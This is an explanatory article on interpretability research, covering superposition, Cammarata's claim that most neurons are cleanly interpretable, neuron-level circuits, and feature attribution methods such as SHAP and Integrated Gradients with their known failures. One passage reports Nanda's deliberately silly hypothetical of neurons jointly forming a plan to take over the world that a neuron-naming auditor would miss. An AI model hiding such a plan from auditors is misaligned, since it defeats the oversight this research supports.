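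Researchers usually name a neuron after what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, presented individual neurons as the building blocks of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. But some of the classifier's neurons seemed to fit no single name. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things with no evident connection.

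Neurons in language models looked harder to explain. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to explain neurons automatically, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

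One response is to accept that a neuron has several meanings and describe each of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the inputs that most strongly activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of groups and aims to describe each group separately. This may produce better labels, but it doesn't explain why a network would use the same neuron for cats and cars.

### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer has two neurons, we can plot their activations as a point on paper. A feature's direction is the way that point moves when the feature is present.

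In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct the list. When the features were rare, the networks learned to represent more of them than they had neurons. In one arrangement, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for a general audience, two neurons represent three features arranged in a triangle.

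The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. Features A, B and C each get an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C each give −0.5, which is the overlap between any two of these arrows. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which correctly shows that only A is present.

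The network makes mistakes only when more than one feature is present. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the network rebuilds each feature at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the network detects none of them.

The triangle works better than giving A and B a neuron each and ignoring C when the features are rare, but not when they are common. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, and the alternative's is *p*. If each feature appears once in a hundred inputs, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, or 66 times as much. If each feature appears in half of all inputs, the triangle is slightly worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.50.

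Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a network could store far more than 1,000 rare features with little interference. Many of the features networks represent are rare enough for this. For example, some neurons in vision models respond to both poetry and dice, which seldom appear in the same picture.

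The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but the cat and car neuron may not be a case of it, because a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose feature A raises two neurons by 0.7 each, while feature B raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions are perpendicular, so the network can recover each feature perfectly.

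If superposition is widespread, interpreting neurons one by one works poorly, because the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Many researchers therefore turned to the larger dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn.

### A second look at the cat and car neuron

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research startup, and describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

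He had looked at the images for the cat and car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. He then saw a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

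Thinking of the neuron as a V detector lets a person predict more than thinking of it as a cat and car neuron. Only the new name gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table. It also gives a reason to expect no response to a snail's shell, which is what Cammarata found. This is strong evidence only if the name came before the test, because a person who has already seen all the images can often find a phrase that covers them.

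Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of meanings come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

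Superposition implies that a neuron responds to unrelated things, whereas recursive generalization implies that those things are related. But a chain of relations can connect things that have little in common. For example, "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and nobody who knew only the neuron's original meaning would have predicted that it would respond to that phrase. If any chain of plausible links counts as generalization, the recursive generalization hypothesis becomes hard to disprove.

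Cammarata's result on the last layer of InceptionV1 challenges superposition more directly. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons there. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, it is hard to see why changes that left the model the same size would separate them. He attributes the earlier finding to design problems that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made them look even less coherent. His result covers only one image model and depends on what he counts as easy to interpret.

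### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay also includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in many newer language models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and the two poles may represent different things. For example, B pushes neuron 2 in the triangle up, and C pushes it down. An audit of poles would count two poles that each represent one thing, even though the neuron represents two. The 90% figure is therefore a share of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would represent a single thing at each pole.

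Some news reports cite the 90% alongside the 1.7% from 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the essay, warned on thezvi that the two numbers are not comparable. A figure in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* allows a closer comparison with the 2023 project because it concerns the same model.

| Year | Model | What researchers examined | What counted as success | Share |
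|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | About 307,000 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captured over half the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with offshoots | About 90% |

The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. But Cammarata had better AI tools in 2026 and applied a different standard. A phrase can correctly describe what a neuron's strongest inputs share but predict its activation poorly on other inputs, so a neuron that counted as a success in 2026 could have failed by the 2023 standard.

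*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies several standards researchers use to judge whether a neuron or other unit has a single meaning. The unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role in the computation, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a neuron that responds to V shapes has a short description, but it would be a bad cat detector because V-shaped flames also activate it.

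Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier.

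Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper with results from models of up to trillions of parameters. It had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute, and after the 30 October revision Head Topics still described the findings as unverified and not peer reviewed. For now, the 90% is an estimate of the share of poles that one very experienced researcher can name with help from AI. That estimate would be useful even if the names turn out to describe many of the neurons imperfectly.

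### A few hundred neurons that control a behaviour

Researchers can also start from a feature and look for the neurons that represent it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect features of a text from the activations of only *k* neurons, and varied *k* to see how many neurons each feature was spread across. For example, if one neuron is enough to tell whether a text is in French, that feature is concentrated. A successful classifier shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

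*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, uses by changing its activations. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Some sentences had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

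For each type of sentence, the researchers used 300 examples to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new examples. They also did the reverse, removing the chosen neurons and leaving the rest alone. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 such neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. The model's attention layers kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons did not produce the preference on their own.

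Earlier studies seemed to show that explaining a model's behavior takes many more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices of method. The earlier studies measured a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step reduced the number needed by a factor of about 100. Estimating each neuron's contribution more accurately closed the remaining gap. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original model, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations.

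This supports Cammarata's advice to study neurons directly, but it does not confirm his claim about their meanings. A behaviour can depend on only 200 neurons even if each does several unrelated things in other sentences.

### Features that lie on curves

Researchers who study superposition or search for single-meaning neurons usually treat a feature as something that varies in strength, such as being more or less French or more or less V-shaped. Some features, such as the months of the year, do not fit this pattern. December is next to January, so no single scale from low to high can place every month beside its neighbours. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites research showing that language models represent months and days of the week as loops.

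Goodfire's example is a small model that predicts the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. When the researchers plotted the model's activations for different positions of the car, the points formed a curve, with neighbouring positions side by side. When they shifted the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they shifted them in a straight line between two points on the curve, the images became garbled, and the car jumped to a different place wherever the line crossed the curve. Moving the car smoothly therefore required knowing the shape of the curve as well as its endpoints.

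A neuron that tracks position along a curve can also look polysemantic when it isn't. The network that added numbers modulo 113 placed each number on a circle. At frequency 14, one coordinate on that circle is highest for the number 0, then for 8 and 105, then for 16 and 97. These inputs look arbitrary, but a single cosine formula covers all of them.

Sparse autoencoders can have trouble with curves too. Goodfire found a set of activations in a language model that ordered words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. A sparse autoencoder split it into 23 entries. Automatic labels linked these entries to things such as words beginning with "Port", the word "Horde" in gaming and terms for statistical correlation, but none mentioned rhyme.

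### Naming a neuron and explaining a computation

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. A neuron's name describes when it is active, not what the rest of the network does as a result, so Hilton's claim is compatible with an audit that leaves only 2–4% of poles unexplained.

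Neurons for "Dallas" and "capital" might both be active in a language model when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and also when someone asks whether Dallas is a capital. The answers differ because of how these neurons combine with others. Nanda makes a similar point in a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An auditor who had named both neurons correctly would not notice the plan.

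Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, answers a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons their program selected, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group's effect, they multiplied its activations by a chosen number. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

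These experiments show what will happen if part of the network changes, which a list of names could not. The names alone might even have misled a reader. One neuron in the "Dallas" group had a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group was described as detecting words ending in "un".

Connections are also far more numerous than neurons. In the verb task, about 200 neurons with all their connections intact preserved the model's behaviour almost perfectly. When the researchers instead started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

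Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it "highly speculative". Arora and colleagues also think neurons are worth studying directly, but acknowledge that a reasonably complete account of even one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

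## How feature attribution scores the inputs

Feature attribution scores the input features rather than the neurons. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% used it, in 16 varieties. Respondents more often chose an explanation method because it was easy to implement than because rigorous research supported it.

These varieties can give different scores for the same output. We can see why with a two-input model, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂², which gives the volume of a box with height *x*₁ and a square base of width *x*₂. When both inputs are 1, the volume is 1. How much of that volume comes from the height, and how much from the width?

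### Small changes and single removals

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, but here the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The slope of *f* is *x*₂² with respect to the height and 2*x*₁*x*₂ with respect to the width, so at (1, 1) the scores are 1 and 2. Making the box 0.01 taller adds 0.01 to its volume, and making it 0.01 wider adds about 0.02. In an image classifier, each pixel has a slope. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these slopes to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a given answer.

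Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, because a small change would not affect the output. But the input still matters, because the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

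Occlusion avoids this problem by removing one feature completely and measuring how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering one part of an image at a time with a grey square. Removing a feature means replacing it with its value in the baseline, the reference input. If the baseline for the box is (0, 0), removing either the height or the width reduces the volume to 0, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the volume is only 1.

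Occlusion can also give too little credit. The loan applicant described earlier had 10 points and needed 6. She could lose any one of her job, home, credit record and savings and still get the loan, so occlusion gives all four a score of 0 for the decision. No single item was essential, but she would be wrong to conclude that none of them helped.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a method called Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *b* to the actual input *x*. It then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

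score of feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line from *b* to *x*

For the box, this means growing it from nothing while keeping its height and width equal. When the height and width are both *t*, the slopes are *t*² and 2*t*². As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the slopes average 1/3 and 2/3. Each input moved by 1, so these averages are also the scores. For the output that levels off, the slope is 1 for half the distance from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

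A computer approximates the average by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. With 10 points, the scores for the box are 0.385 and 0.770, for a total of 1.155. With 100 points, the total is 1.015. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total each time. The method needs a model with usable gradients, so it does not work on decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

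### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. According to *shapr* (2025), Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to propose using them to explain a model's predictions, in 2010. Lundberg and Lee based a method called SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

The calculation starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. It records how much the output changes when each feature arrives, then averages over every possible order. If the box gets its height first, the volume stays at 0 until the width arrives and adds 1. If it gets its width first, the height adds 1. Each therefore has an average of 1/2. In general, with *M* features, the formula is:

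score of feature *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features give more than a million sets to evaluate, and the digit network's 784 pixels give far too many for any computer. Most software therefore evaluates a sample or uses a particular model's structure to simplify the calculation.

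Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ because they take different routes from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how the two are related. If we cut the growth in height and width into many tiny steps and shuffled them all together, the average scores would approach those of Integrated Gradients. It is hard to say which route is better. When a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

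### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to a complex model's behaviour around one input:

1. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of copies with random pieces missing. In an image, the missing patches turn grey.
3. It runs the complex model on each copy.
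4. It gives each copy a weight, which is lower for copies that are less like the original.
5. It fits a linear model that uses only a few of the pieces, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores.

The complete box has a volume of 1, and the three other versions, with the height, the width or both set to zero, have no volume. No linear model fits all four exactly. Suppose each missing input multiplies a version's weight by *q*, a number between 0 and 1. The best fit then gives the height and the width a score of 1/(1 + *q*) each. As *q* falls from near 1 to near 0, LIME's neighbourhood narrows and the scores rise from about 1/2, like the Shapley values, to about 1, like those from occlusion. The user sets *q* indirectly, by choosing the width of the neighbourhood. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that it is unclear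 what aspect of an explanation this setting is supposed to control.

Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, must fit the complete input and the empty one exactly. Among the remaining copies, it gives the most weight to those with almost all or almost none of their features. With four features, for instance, a copy with one or three present has twice the weight of a copy with two.

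LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it can explain any kind of model. But the pieces it divides an input into limit the explanations it can give. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", whose predictions no list of important patches could explain.

### Five answers about one box

The table compares the scores for the box under two baselines, with the height's score first.

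| Method | Question | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this input changed slightly? | 1, 2 | 1, 2 (uses no baseline) |
| Occlusion | How much would the output fall if only this input returned to its baseline? | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | If all the inputs moved steadily from the baseline together, how much of the change would come through this one? | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
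| Shapley values | If the inputs left the baseline one at a time in random order, how much would this one change the output on average? | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| LIME | What coefficient does this input have in the linear model that best fits nearby versions? | Between 1/2 and 1 for each | 0, 1 |

Every score is correct for the question beside it, but people make mistakes when they read it as the answer to a different question. For example, the height has a Shapley value of 1/2, but removing it would reduce the volume to zero, not halve it. A model that averaged its two inputs would also have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 here, and removing one of its inputs would halve the output.

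The methods disagree about the box because it multiplies its inputs together. If we explain the loan applicant's total points instead of the lender's decision, and let LIME use all four items, every method gives the job a score of 4, the home 3, the credit record 2 and the savings 1.

### Grad-CAM heat maps

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions of an image instead of pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, 14 by 14 in some well-known networks, that roughly shows where it responded. To explain an answer of "cat", Grad-CAM finds the slope of the cat score with respect to every activation in a grid and averages these slopes to get a weight for that detector. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids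 together and replaces negative totals with zero, which gives a heat map of the regions that favour "cat". This is much faster than covering the image patch by patch, but a grid of 196 cells is coarse. It may show that the cat's head mattered without showing whether the network responded to the ears or the whiskers.

### What the axioms guarantee

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows how much credit each input deserves. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for an experiment that could judge these methods, but in every one they considered, a strange result could come from the model, the altered inputs or the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

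The most prominent axiom is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy it, so each method's scores for the box add up to 1, while the gradient's add up to 3. Completeness is useful when the output is a quantity that someone has to account for. If a model sets one customer's insurance premium at £600 and the baseline customer's at £400, the scores divide the extra £200 among the inputs.

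Linearity applies to models that combine the outputs of other models. For example, if a bank averages the ratings of two networks, each feature's score for the combined rating should be the average of its scores for the two networks.

A rule could satisfy both of these axioms without showing which inputs matter, for example by always dividing the change in output equally among the inputs. Another axiom, often called dummy, excludes this rule by requiring a score of 0 for any input that the model ignores. Symmetry requires equal scores for two interchangeable inputs if their values match each other in both the actual input and the baseline.

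Even these four axioms together do not single out one method. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all of them and still disagree about the box. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when inputs can vary continuously. To single out either method, they add the requirement that changing a feature's units must not change its score, along with one axiom specific to that method:

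- **Integrated Gradients:** if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs.
- **Shapley values:** if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it must never lower that input's score.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients was unique. They offer four new sets of axioms that do single it out. Both extra requirements seem mathematically reasonable to me, but neither follows from the everyday question of which input mattered more.

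Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. This is sensible if the aim is to give credit to inputs, but the scores then cannot show how a network works inside. The networks that added by the Clock and Pizza methods gave the same answer to every sum, so the Shapley values for those answers would also be the same, as long as the baseline was a valid sum too.

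### Choices that change the scores

In the table, the baseline (1, 0) represents a box that already has its full height but no width, so all the volume is attributed to the width. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using a similar baseline to explain a rejected loan. It would match the applicant on whatever she cannot change, such as her age, so that only features within her control receive scores. But if a lender always used a baseline with the applicant's own postcode, the postcode would score 0 however heavily the model relied on it.

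For image networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores 0, even if it is part of the black patch around a panda's eye. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several alternatives and discusses what each assumes about a missing feature.

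SHAP software often fills in absent features with a range of values instead of one baseline. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The marginal approach draws these values from the data without regard to the features that are present, while the conditional approach draws only values consistent with those features.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and does not use region. Half the applicants have high incomes and live in the north, and the rest have lower incomes and live in the south. The scores for a high earner from the north must add up to 0.5, the difference between that applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. The marginal approach gives all of it to income. The conditional approach gives 0.25 to income and 0.25 to region, because knowing that someone lives in the north is enough to predict an output of 1.

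An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses region needs the marginal scores, because the conditional scores would wrongly suggest that it does. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression, where the conditional approach gave non-zero scores to seven features that the model did not use. However, the marginal approach runs the model on combinations that never occurred in the data, such as a high earner from the south. *shapr* warns that this can be misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

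Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. As a shortcut, they also proposed assuming that features are independent, which turns the conditional averages into marginal ones. The "SHAP values" in two reports may therefore measure different things. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional approach as standard, but notes that the probabilities it needs are usually unknown, so software has to estimate them.

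Sampling adds random error. If a program estimated the box's Shapley values from 100 random orders, the score for the height would typically be off by about 0.05, and halving that error would take four times as many orders. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns of similar uncertainty in LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate.

### Faults that attribution has exposed

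Attribution scores depend on many choices, but they can still help developers find a fault, because developers can investigate a suspicious score by other means. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which should have affected their contributions. The researchers examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically.

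Other discoveries concern shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a winning entry in an image recognition competition that relied on copyright tags to recognise horses. For years, neither the organisers nor the participants had noticed that many of the horse photographs carried these tags.

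Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the words LIME scored highest included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On pages from religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69.0%.

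The same paper describes a famous classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this fault deliberately, using 20 hand-picked photographs, to see whether people would notice it. The classifier is sometimes wrongly cited as an accidental discovery.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They counted the photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. To correct this, they added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number the same, then retrained the network. The original network was 82% accurate at test time, and the retrained one reached 90% on a more balanced set of images.

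## Where feature attribution fails

Scores from most attribution methods do not show what would happen to the output if an input changed, though people often use them for this purpose. The single-input model *f*(*x*) = 6*x* − 5*x*² illustrates the problem. Its output is 0 when *x* is 0, rises to 1.8 when *x* is 0.6, and falls to 1 when *x* is 1.

Suppose *x* is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness assigns the whole change in output to the only input, so its score must be +1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give this answer. But the slope at 1 is −4, and raising *x* to 1.1 cuts the output to 0.55. Someone who relied on the positive score and raised *x* to increase the output would reduce it instead. The score compares only the outputs at 0 and 1, so it doesn't show how the output changes just above 1.

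### Why no reading of the scores is safe

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. It treats the user as running a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and must choose between two claims about the model near the actual input, such as "raising income raises the output" and "raising income lowers the output". The user may follow any rule, including a randomized one.

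Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the lowest probability that the user chooses the first claim, taken over all the models for which that claim is true. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second claim. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. By the theorem, the two numbers can never add up to more than 1 for complete and linear methods. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing, because a biased coin does equally well. For example, someone who ignores the scores and randomly picks the second claim 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1.

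The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include some that behave in either of the two ways within that range and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Attribution scores are a reliable guide to what a linear model will do, because linear models don't meet it.

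The proof works much like the opening example. We first make the model's output either rise or fall between 0.9 and 1.1. We can then choose the output at the baseline of 0 to make the score any number, and join the two parts with a straight line. A rising model and a falling model can therefore both have a score of +1, so any rule based on the score must give the same answer for both. The linearity axiom extends the argument to models with many inputs. In the form used here, it requires that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its function would get alone.

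"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case. For every model a rule gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong, so users need some other reason to think the rule is right about their own model. This does not mean that half the conclusions people draw from SHAP are wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, across a family of simple curves, the score can have the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. One example is *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard bell curve. If the input is 1 and the baseline values average 0, with an average square of 0.75, the slope at the input is 2*a* − 1 but the score is 0.25*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

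### Trained networks and direct queries

Real training might produce networks better behaved than the theorem allows for. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image-based. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time in small steps, by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. This showed directly whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the attribution scores predicted these results.

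SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this is less worrying because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know about one pixel. The tabular results matter more, since lenders and hospitals use SHAP on this kind of data.

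Querying the model directly works better. In the opening example, two queries show that the output is 1 at *x* = 1 and 0.55 at *x* = 1.1. Suppose instead that a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 at any point as the input rises by up to 0.05. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than the input. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random queries would detect it with a probability of about 91%.

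The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to be changed together. For ten features, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. This is practical for many models, but the user has to specify exactly what they want to know, which attribution scores don't require.

### A score of zero for the input that decides

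Huang and Marques-Silva showed that SHAP can also rank features in the wrong order when they take only a few values (cited in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026, *The Attribution Impossibility*). The theorem does not cover this case.

A shop charges members £1 for delivery. Other customers pay £4 for a small order and nothing for a large one. If the four combinations of membership and order size are equally common, the average charge is £1.50. A member who places a large order pays £1, so her scores must add up to −£0.50.

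If membership comes first, it lowers the charge from £1.50 to £1, and order size then changes nothing. If order size comes first, it lowers the charge to £0.50, the average for large orders, and membership then adds £0.50. Averaging over the two sequences gives membership a score of 0 and order size a score of −£0.50. Yet a member pays £1 whatever she buys, so her membership is a sufficient reason for the charge and the size of her order is irrelevant to it.

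The SHAP scores correctly divide the 50p difference between the customer's charge and the average, but the division depends on what non-members pay, which does not affect her. If she asked why she was charged £1, she would get the wrong answer from a list of features ranked by score.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, and looking at it isn't enough to tell whether it reflects what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on that learning. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that looks the same without the learned weights can't be showing what the network learned.

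The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. A combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM did too.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after many more had been. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the scores.

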